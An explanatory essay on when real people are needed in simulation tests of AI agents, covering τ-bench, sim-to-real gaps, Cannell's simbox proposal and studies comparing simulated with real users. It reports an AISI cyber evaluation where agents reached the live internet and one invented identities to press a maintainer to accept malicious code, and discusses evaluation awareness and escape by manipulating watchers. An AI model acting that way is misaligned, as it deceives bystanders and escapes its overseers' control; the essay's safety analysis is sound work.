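# Using humans in simulation testing of AI systems: when people are needed and how to include them safely

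## What a simulation test is, and the parts people can play in it

A simulation test of an AI system runs the system in an artificial environment and records what it does. Robotics and military training have long used simulation because a mistake with real equipment can wreck a machine or injure somebody. Testers now also use it for AI systems that hold conversations and act on a person's behalf. These tests need somebody for the system to talk to, and a language model usually plays that part. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists customer service, software engineering, clinical diagnosis and social interaction among the fields where testers do this. Using a language model is cheap and quick, and testers can repeat the test at will, but the results may not hold for real people.

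*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in an imaginary shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or one exchange on a delivered order, so she cannot do both. If she has to choose, she will take the option that saves her the most money, but she wants to know how much each would save. She is in debt and sad, and her messages are very short.

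A language model plays Mei Davis, with those facts in its instructions. The agent that serves her is another language model. It has the shop's policy and fifteen software tools for reading and changing the shop's records, but it cannot see her instructions and has to ask what she wants. The model playing Mei sees the conversation but not what the agent does to the records. When it ends the conversation, a checking program compares the shop's database with the one correct final state, in which the bottle is returned, the refund goes to a particular credit card and nothing else has changed. The program also searches the agent's messages for "54.04", the price of the bottle, and "41.64", presumably the saving on the exchange. The agent scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

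The agent is the system under test. The imaginary shop is a simulation sandbox, a closed, artificial environment where an AI system runs so that its actions do not reach the outside world. A wrong refund there costs nobody any money. Mei Davis is a simulated person, a program that stands in for a human in a test. More specifically, she is a simulated user, because she plays the agent's customer.

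No people take part while this test runs. Beforehand, people wrote the shop's policy, Mei's instructions and the answer key, and they revised the instructions until only one outcome was possible. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the check can still miss violations of the shop's policy. An agent that sends the bottle back without asking Mei to confirm has broken the policy but can still score 1.

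### The parts real people can play

If a woman at a keyboard replaces the program behind Mei Davis, she is a participant, meaning a real person who knowingly interacts with the system under test. Zhou and colleagues made this change with 451 adults, whom they recruited through the crowd-work site Prolific, and left the shop and its rules as they were. The participant's wording, patience and mistakes now reach the agent, and its replies reach her. This exchange can harm her, since she may reveal something personal that ends up in a log, and the system may mislead, insult or upset her. A robot can also cause physical harm. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that a robot can do well in simulation merely by exploiting the simulator's errors, and that moving such behaviour into the real world can endanger anyone nearby.

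The 451 adults had no refunds of their own to claim. Each played the customer in one of the written tasks, which makes them actors, or participants who follow a script. Most of what an actor sends the system is invented (a name, an order number, a grievance), which protects her privacy fairly well but doesn't protect her from what the system sends back. The script also makes the test somewhat less realistic, because an actor loses no money when the refund fails. Zhou and colleagues count the role-play among the limits of their study.

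A person can also contribute to a test through recordings of what she said or did earlier. Information then flows only from her to the test, and she may never hear of it. The risks to her are a breach of privacy and a use of her words that she would have refused. Recordings also lack answers to questions that nobody asked at the time. Testers get round this by training a simulated user on the recordings, but the result depends on whose recordings they have. He, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents*, trained simulated users on 10,000 conversations from each of two existing collections. Confused, impatient, sceptical and incoherent users were rare in both, so the researchers had to give the few examples extra weight and have a language model rephrase some of them.

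An observer watches or scores the test without interacting with the system, and reports her verdict to the testers. In a study by He and colleagues, at least three people judged each item alongside a language model that did the same job. In the refund test, an observer could notice the missing confirmation, which the database check does not catch. The material itself can harm her if the test is designed to draw out abuse or cruelty and she has to read it for hours. One person may play more than one part. After each conversation, the actors in the Prolific study filled in a survey on whether the agent had succeeded and on six qualities of the exchange. They were judging conversations they had taken part in, so a safeguard designed for only one of the two parts would have protected them poorly.

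A safety operator is an observer with the duty and the means to stop the test. Information flows almost entirely to her, and she sends back only the order to stop. Mei Davis's shop doesn't need one, but a cyber evaluation at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 did. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, security monitoring picked up unusual traffic leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July, the team that ran the evaluation began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and staff had ended every run within an hour of the alert. By then the trouble had been going on for three days. The alarm came from general network monitoring because nobody had built a monitor to watch this evaluation as it ran. A safety operator in that position bears the strain of harm she learns about too late to prevent, and perhaps the blame for it.

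The people at the other end of that traffic were bystanders, meaning people outside the test who never agreed to it and may be affected by it. AISI had set its agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network and had left the internet open so that they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Information flowed both ways, much as it does with a participant, because the agent researched the project's maintainers and wrote to them, and their replies shaped what it did next. But a participant has agreed to the exchange and can leave it, while the maintainer did not know there was a test. The possible harms to bystanders include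 deception, a compromised computer, and time lost dealing with a fake person.

### Live, virtual and constructive simulations

The armed forces' standard way of sorting simulations is by whether the people and the equipment are real. DoD (1998), a glossary from the US Department of Defense, defines three kinds. A live simulation has real people operating real systems, as when soldiers take their own tanks onto a training ground. A virtual simulation has real people operating simulated systems, like a pilot in a flight simulator. A constructive simulation has simulated people operating simulated systems. According to the glossary, real people may feed inputs into a constructive simulation but have no part in determining the outcome. The people who wrote Mei Davis's instructions had much the same role.

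The refund test is therefore constructive. When the Prolific participants replaced the language model, the test became virtual, because real people were using a pretend shop. If a company put the same agent on its own website, where refunds move real money, the test would be live. Jacob Cannell's proposed "simbox", a simulation sandbox whose AI inhabitants grow up without knowledge of the real world, is constructive by design.

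In all three versions of the refund test, the agent is the same software that the company would deploy. If the agent counts as the equipment, a version with simulated people has them working real equipment, and DoD admits that its scheme has no category for this (its own example is smart vehicles). For the safety of a test, it seems better to count the shop as the equipment, because whether the shop is real determines whether the agent's actions have real consequences.

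The glossary also describes the borders between the categories as unclear, because people can participate to any degree. AISI's evaluation, for example, was constructive by design, with a simulated network and no people in it. Virtual machines sealed the agents off from AISI's other systems but not from the internet, so the environment was not closed in the sense that a simulation sandbox requires, and the agents could reach live people. A test belongs in the category that matches what the system can reach, whatever its designers intended. The categories also cover only people who operate the equipment. Sandia's *LVC (Live-Virtual Constructive)*, an American national laboratory's page on such systems, describes live assets as real people in real locations using real equipment, which leaves out the person who scores the exercise and the farmer next to the training ground.

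### Distribution shift and the sim-to-real gap

A test score holds for the kinds of people who were in the test. Suppose that a customer-service agent succeeds with 90% of patient users and with 50% of impatient ones (the figures are invented). If every simulated user is patient, the agent scores 90%. If the real customers are half patient and half impatient, it succeeds with

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%

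of them. Nothing about the agent has changed between the two figures.

This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it encounters in use, which are called "out of distribution". *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets for studying such shifts, treats a population as a weighted mixture of groups. The sum above follows the same pattern, multiplying each group's success rate by its share of the population and adding the results. *WILDS* also distinguishes two kinds of shift that call for different responses. In the first, the groups stay the same and only their shares change. A tester who has measured both success rates can then calculate the score for any mix. In this example, every extra ten percentage points of impatient customers lowers the overall success rate by four points.

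Sometimes a simulation leaves out a group entirely, so the tester has no success rate for that group to include in the average. If all the simulated users were patient, the tester would not know the 50% success rate with impatient customers. If half the real customers were impatient, the overall rate could be anywhere between 45% (the agent fails with every impatient customer) and 95% (it never fails with one). Ten thousand more conversations with patient users would measure the 90% success rate for that group very precisely but would not narrow this range. Where groups differ, Koh and colleagues usually judge a system by its result for the worst group, which is 50% in this example and would be more informative to an impatient customer than the average.

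Impatience is a realistic choice for the example. When He and colleagues changed only the simulated user's manner in airline and retail tasks, the success rates of three then-frontier models fell by as much as 35%, 46% and 17%. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), agents apologised far more often when simulated users were impatient. Both experiments swapped one simulated user for another, so they are good evidence that agents react to a customer's manner but weak evidence about how real impatient customers behave.

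The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a result obtained in simulation and the result obtained with real people or in the real world. In the invented example it is 20 percentage points. Roboticists are careful to keep this difference in results apart from the difference between the two environments. Aljalbout and colleagues use "reality gap" for the environments and "performance gap" for the results, and define the latter as

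G = | J(simulation) − J(reality) |

where J is the average performance of one and the same system in each setting. The "sim-to-real gap" as defined here is their performance gap. They point out that nobody can remove the reality gap completely and that nobody has to, because a system that copes with the differences will perform alike in both places. The same goes for simulated people. If the agent served impatient customers as well as patient ones, a test with only patient users would be wrong about people and right about the score. Mei Davis does not have to be sad in the way a human being is sad. She has to resemble real customers in the respects to which the agent reacts, and the trouble is that a tester seldom knows in advance which those are.

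The formula takes an absolute value, so it doesn't show the direction of the error, which matters a great deal when deciding whether to release a system. Testers will be too cautious if simulated customers are harder to serve than real ones, and too confident if they are easier. Most of the general-purpose simulators that Zhou and colleagues compared with people were easier to serve.

Which people can help close a gap depends on its cause. *Physical AI* (2026) describes several kinds of gap, including a distribution gap, where the simulation leaves out situations the robot will meet, and an objective gap, where success in simulation is not real success. In its example of an objective gap, a robot gets full marks for pushing a part in to the right depth, although the part would not hold in a real fixture. The refund test can have both gaps. If impatient customers are missing, the tester needs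 impatient participants or recordings of impatient people. If the database check passes a refund that nobody confirmed, adding participants won't help while the same program does the scoring, so the tester needs an observer or a better check. Either gap grows in a closed loop, where each action affects the next situation. A conversation is a closed loop because a misread message leads to a poor reply, and the customer then answers that reply.

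Anyone who designs a test like this one, or decides how much to trust it, has three questions to answer. Does the test need people, or would the result hold with simulated ones? If it needs people, when should they enter? Starting early exposes them to a system nobody yet understands, while starting late leaves the system's faults in place for longer. And how can the tester keep people safe, including those who only watch and those who never agreed to take part?

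## The argument over leaving humans out of the simulated world

Jacob Cannell, who proposed the simbox, thinks testing a very capable AI mostly doesn't require people inside the simulation. He defended this view in 2022 on the internet forum LessWrong, in comments on Team Shard's post *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme*. Team Shard was a research group trying to train a language model on text adventures to see how such models acquire values. Cannell argued that developers should raise an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the breadth of human ability, in a sealed simulation where it cannot find out what it is.

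One commenter favoured sandbox tests but did not think they were enough. A developer might run the "seed" code (the design and training program, without anything the system has learned) in a sandbox and get a well-behaved AGI, then run the same code with access to the real world and get a dangerous one. Cannell called this an out-of-distribution (OOD) problem that developers could solve by building enough different scenarios. He thought this was easier in some ways than simulating a nuclear weapon, which requires accurate physics, because he believes that intelligence and alignment work the same way under very different physics. The commenter then asked whether the simbox would include actual humans, suggesting that leaving them out would be "a pretty big OOD problem" and asking how anyone could include them safely.

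Cannell replied that humans might be present "perhaps in the early stages, but not required once it's running", and that human observers would have a role later. He called the matter mostly tangential and did not address the question about safety. Most of his answer is in a longer post that he was already halfway through writing. It was published the same year under the title *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, or *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* for short.

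### Cannell's design

Cannell defines alignment as how far one agent steers the world in the direction that other agents would steer it if they could. To measure this, the builders put agents in situations where their choices affect others who want something different. The agents grow up in the simulated world, where they compete and cooperate to survive. In the largest tests, one of them eventually wins enough power to decide everyone's fate. The winner can give up its own life to revive the others and give them lasting power, or it can rule forever to their detriment. Cannell does not count conquest itself as a failure, because an aligned agent might take over to stop a worse one.

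The winner's choice is only informative if it doesn't know that anyone is testing it. Cannell takes this seriously enough to want control over the simulated religions. An agent that expects a god to judge it after death has a selfish reason to behave well, and the people running the test can't easily tell that apart from altruism. So his agents should believe in no divine judgement, or in one that rewards something unrelated to kindness. (One Aztec paradise was reserved for people who died of lightning, drowning or particular diseases.)

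The agents also live in a low-tech world and lack the concepts of computation and simulation. Magic replaces technology as something difficult to master and dangerous to misuse. Cannell expects the agents' ignorance to keep the test valid and also to contain them, because what a mind can do depends on what it has had the chance to learn. He writes that Einstein would probably have been a farmer or a nobody if he had grown up in a village around 400 BCE.

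Nearly all the people in this design work outside the simulated world. Writers invent the worlds, and random panels of judges watch the agents and score their alignment, using tools to search their thoughts and behaviour. The builders combine these scores and train narrow AI systems to predict them, so that scoring can keep up with the number of tests. The only people inside the world control human avatars and help guide the agents' early training. Cannell allows that some careful participation may be necessary to start the first population, presumably because new agents would otherwise have nobody to learn from.

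He also describes a way of judging that uses no people. When a world ends, the builders copy out all the losing agents, living and dead, and let them choose which winner's world they would like to live in.

Information generally flows out of the simulation but not into it. Cannell hopes this will avoid deception, because agents that never see the judges' scores cannot learn to please the judges during their lives. But the builders use the scores to decide which designs to develop further. After many rounds, the surviving designs will be the ones that scored well, and some may have done so without being altruistic.

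If the judges can read the agents' thoughts, that would help them catch these. In the LessWrong thread, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that an inner monologue captures only a narrow slice of what a mind is doing, and that he can switch his own off. Cannell answered that many highly intelligent people think in words, so an AI that does the same need not be less capable. That may resolve the concern about capability, but it doesn't show how much of the AI's thinking a judge would see.

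### Watching and playing

Cannell expects simboxes to have entertainment value and sees little risk in streaming them like television. Active participation is riskier, he writes, because human players "have their own motivations and desires". He doesn't elaborate, but one reason may be that players, unlike viewers, break the outward-only rule by sending information into the world with every move. They also know what the agents must not find out. A player might use a modern word by accident, tell an agent the truth out of boredom, or play the villain and teach the agents something about other people that the builders never intended. A rehearsed actor would be safer than a member of the public, but a single slip could still spoil the run.

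In all of these cases, the risk is to the test. Cannell's essay has a section on what the builders owe the simulated agents, including sparing them pain where possible and archiving them so they can be revived later, but no such section on the people who play the avatars or sit on the panels.

Watching may not be harmless either. Cannell concedes in a footnote that a hypothetical superintelligence in a well-designed simulation might still have one way to escape, by manipulating humans, and the humans it could reach would be those watching. He sets this aside because he expects the first AGIs to be roughly as intelligent as people and to know nothing of the outside world. His low estimate of the risk to viewers therefore holds only for such agents.

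### Are humans just one more case?

Cannell's reply to the out-of-distribution worry is that the system should not specialise in human values in the first place. It should learn to discover what any agent values and to help that agent. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. An AI can learn to recognise other agents, work out what they want and act on it, across many kinds of agent and situation.
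2. Builders can find out in a simbox whether a given design produces such an AI.
3. Human beings are one more kind of agent, with one more set of values.
4. A design that passes will therefore learn and serve human values when developers train it among real people.

The conclusion is about designs because most agents trained in a simbox would never leave it. Developers would use the best-performing design to train a new system in the real world. This helps the argument because the new system can learn about people directly instead of relying on what an earlier one learned from simulated villagers.

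It also means that people are present for the part of training that Cannell considers most difficult. His agents start out selfish, driven to learn by a desire for "empowerment" (roughly, having many future options), and become altruistic only as they mature. He warns that if this change comes too late, the result could be powerful selfish agents. That risk falls on other simulated agents in the simbox, but on humans in the final training run. Cannell claims only that this would be safe relative to "deploying new humans", who also start out selfish.

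The commenter doubted that recognising agents was a simple, universal skill. A simple animatronic robot gives people a strong but false impression of agency, and an AGI that tried to empower such robots would be doing the wrong thing. Cannell replied that people also empathise with animals and even hypothetical beings, and that this is best explained as a side effect of a very general mechanism, "arguably overly general!". His reply explains why the mistake happens but doesn't offer a way to prevent it.

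The mistake matters more inside a simbox, because many of the inhabitants would have no minds of their own. Cannell distinguishes agents, which pursue goals, from non-player characters, which the software that runs the world produces as part of the scenery. An AI that is kind to these characters would get the same score whether it cares about minds or about anything that looks like a mind.

In his response to the essay, *Review: LOVE in a simbox* (2022), the blogger Peter McCluskey raised the related worry that an AI might fill the world with beings that look like flourishing humans but lack some inner quality that nobody can check from outside. He proposed testing whether the AI would help him copy his mind into a computer in the way he wanted, without pressing him to go ahead before he was satisfied that the copy was faithful. Cannell agreed that this was a key test but added that it may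 be harder to model in a world without computers, so the ignorance that makes the simbox safe also hinders this test.

Cannell has two reasons to expect that treating human values as one more set will work. First, he believes deep learning is converging on the brain's design, so the simulated agents would already be rather like people. Second, he thinks an AI doesn't need to know anyone's values in detail. Most goals are easier to reach with more options, so an AI that increases people's options will serve them fairly well whatever they want.

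The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes examined the second idea in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022). He grants that a clear-thinking person pursuing empowerment would do much of what people do anyway, such as staying healthy, making friends, learning skills and saving money. But empowerment would give her no reason to have sex or raise children. Byrnes regards most human drives as rough approximations to empowerment, and approximations tend to fail in new environments. He guessed that a full description of what the human brain finds rewarding would take thousands of lines of code, and Cannell said this sounded reasonable.

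McCluskey is willing to believe that empowerment captures more than 95% of human activity, but he does not conclude that an AI would help him by maximising what it took to be his empowerment. If he and Byrnes are right, humans share most of their wants with other agents, but some are particular to humans. Simulated agents that lack those human wants can't be used to test how an AI would treat such wants. Real people could, and so could very faithful imitations, but someone would first have to check the imitations against real people.

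### Realism, containment and variety

The remaining claim is that a simbox can show whether a design works. McCluskey's main concern is that making the simulation realistic enough to test alignment makes it less certain that the AI can't break out. He thinks a small village is probably enough to expose many kinds of psychopathy, but that showing how an AI treats outsiders takes a bigger world. The apparent size of the world matters too. If resources look scarce, the AI may be less ambitious than it would be in reality, but if they look plentiful, it may try to build planet-sized computers, fail, and perhaps work out why.

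In a reply under the review, Cannell proposed dealing with the giant computers by giving the simulated world a physics in which minds are separate from matter and no machine can compute. He saw no reason why alignment should need more realism than intelligence does. But he agreed that a test needs enough other agents of sufficient quality, and perhaps diversity.

He was confident about the quantity. By his estimate, a cluster of 1,000 high-end graphics processors could run between 100 and 1,000 agents at once, at the speed of real life or faster, provided that they share most of their skills, concepts and memories. McCluskey remained sceptical, and the proviso is a serious one for a test that depends on variety. A standard formula from survey statistics shows the effect. If *n* agents react to the AI in partly similar ways, with a correlation of ρ between any two of them, their average reaction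 is only as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. Suppose that there are 1,000 agents and the correlation is 0.1 (an invented figure). Then the test has the equivalent of 1,000 / 100.9, or about ten, independent agents. At a correlation of 0.5 it has two. Cannell recognises the danger and warns that too much sharing would produce a "hivemind". He suggests spreading copies of the same mind over separate worlds, which makes the copying less noticeable but does not add any new kinds of mind. Extra non-player characters cost little, as he points out, but they would all come from the same software.

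Even 1,000 fully independent agents would include only the kinds of mind that the builders' methods produce, and these may not cover the range of real people. When Zhou and colleagues compared simulated customers with real ones, the simulated customers were mostly too easy to serve. Cannell's scenarios could vary endlessly in their monsters, magic and kingdoms and still leave out a person who asks for help, resents getting it and changes her mind halfway through.

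### A game that people would want to play

By contrast, the start-up Encultured AI argued that alignment benchmarks benefit from having human players, and it planned to make a game that people would choose to play.

The players' own motives make such a game useful as a test, though Cannell treats them as a hazard. Someone who plays for fun may have an unscripted wish to win, show off, annoy a friend or build something pretty, and an AI that tries to help her has to work out which. An actor with written instructions brings fewer motives of her own. A popular game would also keep attracting new people, whom the builders would not have to imagine first.

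However, the players would be self-selected, and people who enjoy one kind of game don't represent humanity as a whole. They would also have little at stake. If they can chat freely, the AI will soon hear about the outside world, which rules out Cannell's kind of test. An open game is suited to testing how well an AI gets on with real people whose wishes differ. It can't show what the same AI would do with absolute power and no idea that anyone was watching, which is what Cannell's simbox is meant to test. A developer who wanted to learn both things would need to run both tests, starting with the sealed world.

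### Models that already know about people

Leading AI models are now trained on enormous amounts of human text, which covers people, simulations and very probably AI testing. Cannell had warned that an agent trained on much of the internet could be hard to contain and that its awareness of simulations could spoil the test, "so we shouldn't attempt that". In 2022 he also thought it unlikely that the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, would lead to AGI in its existing form, so he had less reason to plan for such a system. A developer who wanted a true simbox today would have to train a capable model without most of the text that makes current models capable. This adds to the reasons for McCluskey's earlier doubt that simboxes were a competitive way to train an AGI.

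Cannell's problem with religion is worse for a text-trained model. His agents might have believed in an imaginary judge, but a model that has read about AI evaluations has good reason to believe that real judges exist. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, gives it the same motive to behave well that an agent would have if it expected to go to heaven. Keeping the scores secret helps less than it would in a simbox, because the model can guess what the judges are looking for. Developers could remove texts about AI testing from the training data, but a model that knows about computers and experiments might still work out that it is being tested.

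The commenter's worry about leaving people out also changes. Humans are no longer an unfamiliar kind of agent, because the model was trained on text about millions of them. It may still lack practice with a particular person who answers back, gets annoyed and has something to lose. This gap is narrower than the one in the original question, but training on text alone doesn't close it.

Cannell's reason for keeping human players out of a simbox mostly doesn't apply when the model being tested already knows about the modern world. Players could give away what the agents must not find out, but such a model already knows it. The test is riskier for the people in it than a simbox would be, however, because the agents' ignorance also protected the players. An agent that has never heard of the modern world would struggle to exploit someone who lives in it, whereas the AISI agent that invented false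 identities to put pressure on a software maintainer knew very well how such people work.

Testers can still use the parts of the design that never relied on ignorance. They can seal the environment, keep the judges away from the system and their scores out of its training, and build situations in which the system must give something up to help others. One reviewer later commented on *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* that the simbox idea was a valuable guide to testing AI safely even if the rest of the post turned out to be wrong. But none of these measures shows whether a system that treats simulated people well will also treat real people well.

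## How results change when simulated people replace real ones

The only way to tell how much a test loses by using simulated people is to run it with real people and compare the results. Researchers have done this with a cooking game, τ-bench's customer-service tasks and chatbots that answer questions about medical symptoms. Results with real and simulated people differed each time, though not always in the same direction.

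Simulated people can distort a result by behaving differently from real ones. They can also distort it if the system under test detects that they are simulated and treats them differently. Experiments so far have mostly measured how the simulated people behaved.

### Cooking with a partner

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it, and both earn the same reward. Researchers usually trained AIs for two-player games through self-play, in which an AI practises against copies of itself. Self-play had produced programs that did very well against human experts at Go and StarCraft without playing humans during training.

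The researchers suspected that this worked only because those games are competitive. A human opponent's mistake gives the AI a better result than it planned for, while a human partner's mistake hurts them both. In their example, an AI plans for its partner to choose well and takes a path worth 8 points, but it gets 1 point when the partner chooses badly.

To test this, they recorded people playing about 16 games together in each of five kitchens, and trained programs to imitate them. One imitation became the practice partner for a new AI cook. Another, trained on different recordings, stood in for the human in the test. The self-play cooks did extremely well with copies of themselves but far worse with the imitation human. The cook that had practised with an imitation did much better with the imitation human than the self-play cooks did.

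Then 60 people played, each with one type of AI cook. The cook that had practised with an imitation human scored higher than the self-play cooks in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues guess that this was because people adapt. In one kitchen, the self-play cooks kept trying to leave by the same route even when someone was standing in it. People worked this out and moved, but the imitation human never learned to, so in this case the simulation exaggerated the self-play cooks' fault.

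Later work reduced the need for human data in training. Strouse (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained a cook with a population of self-play agents, including earlier, less skilful versions of them. With human partners, this cook outscored both ordinary self-play cooks and cooks trained with a model that imitates humans. But agents that differ in skill may still share the same preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a case in which the human wants to make tomato soup and a cook trained by Strouse's method ruins it by adding onions.

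*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a method that trains an agent with partners who follow deliberately different conventions. In a study with 25 people, this agent beat the average score that players reached with an expert human partner in the one kitchen for which that comparison is available. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) combines simulated partners with a small amount of human data. Both methods needed few or no people during training, but the researchers still tested the agents with human players to see whether the training had worked.

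### How simulated customers behave

In the Prolific study by Zhou and colleagues, people played the τ-bench customer in all 165 tasks, 115 in the shop and 50 at an airline. Three separate groups of participants each completed the full set, producing 495 conversations, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent, including four specially trained to imitate users or sound human.

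They looked for differences in four kinds of behaviour:

- **Communication style.** People were often curt. Of their messages, 29% had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages and people in 15.3%.
- **Sharing information.** Simulated customers tended to give their details early and in full. UserLM-8B, one of the specially trained models, put 4.8 names, numbers or other identifiers into an average message, while people put in 2.6.
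- **Asking for and expressing clarity.** GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people. UserLM-8B hedged in only 3% and expressed certainty about ten times as often as people did.
- **Reacting to errors.** People complained and repeated themselves. Simulated customers were more likely to suggest trying something else, which GPT-4o did in 19.1% of its messages and people in 8.4%.

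These differences add up in one task, where a customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", had to try again when the agent couldn't find him, wasn't sure which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, introduced itself in complete sentences, gave its postcode, said it didn't have the order number, and finished in three turns.

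The figures on reactions to errors are the least reliable because the researchers counted certain words and phrases in all the customer's messages, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. A customer who writes "instead" may simply prefer a different suitcase.

Other studies found similar habits. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) also put people into τ-bench and found polite expressions in 39.2% of simulated customers' messages and 19.9% of people's. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared 146 people with simulated users who were planning trips, recipes, gifts or a course of study. People more often worked step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a whole plan at once, except when choosing gifts. Some of that difference may come from the assistants, because the two groups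 did not always talk to the same models.

### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index. Four of its six parts cover the behaviours above. For each measurement, such as the share of polite messages, they compare the simulator's value M with the human value H:

score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For GPT-4o's politeness, this gives a score of 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Its share of very short messages scores less than 7. The score for each kind of behaviour is the average of its measurements' scores.

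The fifth part measures how closely the agent's success with simulated customers matches its success with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares a language model's ratings of the agent with the ratings people gave in the survey after each conversation. The index is the simple average of the six parts.

The researchers also compared the three groups of people with one another to find out what score a perfect simulator should get. People scored 92.7, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

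| Part of the index | People compared with people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 26.4 |
| Sharing information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 50.8 |
| Reacting to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 48.9 |
| Matching the agent's success | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 91.9 |
| Matching people's ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 72.7 |
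| **User-Sim Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **71.2** | **60.3** |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lowest totals of the 31 models, yet it reproduces the agent's success with people as closely as a second group of people does. A tester who only wants to know how often the agent succeeds might reasonably prefer it to DeepSeek-V3.1. Roboticists make the same distinction between a realistic environment and an accurate result. The total is more useful to someone who wants to read the conversations and learn how customers will behave.

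The four behaviour scores also compare averages across whole groups. A simulator that acts mildly impatient in every conversation could match a population in which most people are patient and a few are furious, even though an agent that copes with mild impatience might fail badly with the furious people.

More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 61.7, both well below the much older GPT-4o. Developers have since released stronger models, and one of these may do better, but a tester would need to check.

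Instructions did not easily fix the problem either. In a trial on 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back, express uncertainty and get frustrated when the agent made mistakes. It became less polite, which is closer to how people behave, but it hedged about twice as often as people and showed even less emotion than before. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The trial tested only one prompt on one model, so a better prompt may exist.

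### Do simulated customers inflate the score?

In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. Its success rates with the four specially trained simulators were below the human figure, which the researchers attributed to those models' difficulty in following complicated instructions. A simulator that loses track of its assigned request can lower the agent's success rate without behaving more like a real customer.

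The agent's 63.6% success rate with real people depends on which conversations the researchers kept. They used a language model to screen out participants who had not followed the script or had filled in the survey carelessly. Of the 51 conversations that one researcher checked by hand, the model had rejected 15, six of which were acceptable. Some screening was necessary, but real customers also misread things and lose interest. If the rejected conversations tended to go badly, the agent's success rate with an unscreened public would be lower, and the simulators would overstate it by even more.

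Seshadri and colleagues got a more complicated result. They tested GPT-4o as the agent on 18 of the shop tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. Their participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and each did four tasks. The Americans were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in three age groups. Most of the resulting groups had about 40 people.

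The agent succeeded with American participants 45.2% of the time. To compare this with simulation, the researchers adapted a measure called expected calibration error:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × | human successᵢ − simulated successᵢ |

Here *i* is a level of difficulty and *wᵢ* is the share of human conversations at that level. An invented example with three levels shows what it measures.

| Level | Share of conversations | Success with simulated users | Success with people | Difference | Share × difference |
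|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.3 | 10% | 30% | 20 | 6 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 60% | 40% | 20 | 8 |
| Easy | 0.3 | 90% | 80% | 10 | 3 |

The calibration error is 6 + 8 + 3 = 17 percentage points. The overall success rates are much closer, at 54% with simulated users and 49% with people, because the underestimate on hard tasks cancels out most of the overestimate on the others. A developer who looked only at the overall rates would think the simulation was nearly right, and would expect too high a success rate if her real customers brought mostly medium tasks.

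For the American participants, the calibration error was 15.1. Simulation seemed to underestimate the agent on the hardest tasks, where it never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. Simulation also seemed to overestimate the agent on moderate tasks, where its success rate was 60% with simulated users and 39.0% with people.

This result conflicts less with Zhou and colleagues' finding than it appears to. Both studies found that simulation was too optimistic overall, by about 5 points in Seshadri and colleagues' study and up to 14 in Zhou and colleagues'. Seshadri and colleagues chose equal numbers of tasks with simulated success rates of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, so the simulated average was 50% by design, compared with 45.2% with people. The studies used different agents and selections of tasks, so there is no reason to expect gaps of the same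 size.

Results also depend on which model simulates the customer. When Seshadri and colleagues ran all 115 shop tasks with four different models as the customer, the same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer could therefore raise an agent's score by almost nine points by changing only the simulated customer.

### How much of the pattern comes from sorting the tasks

The underestimate on the hardest tasks may be due in large part to how Seshadri and colleagues identified those tasks. They ran each task five times with a simulated customer and sorted the tasks by the number of successes. The calculations here are inferred from that design, and Seshadri and colleagues do not report them.

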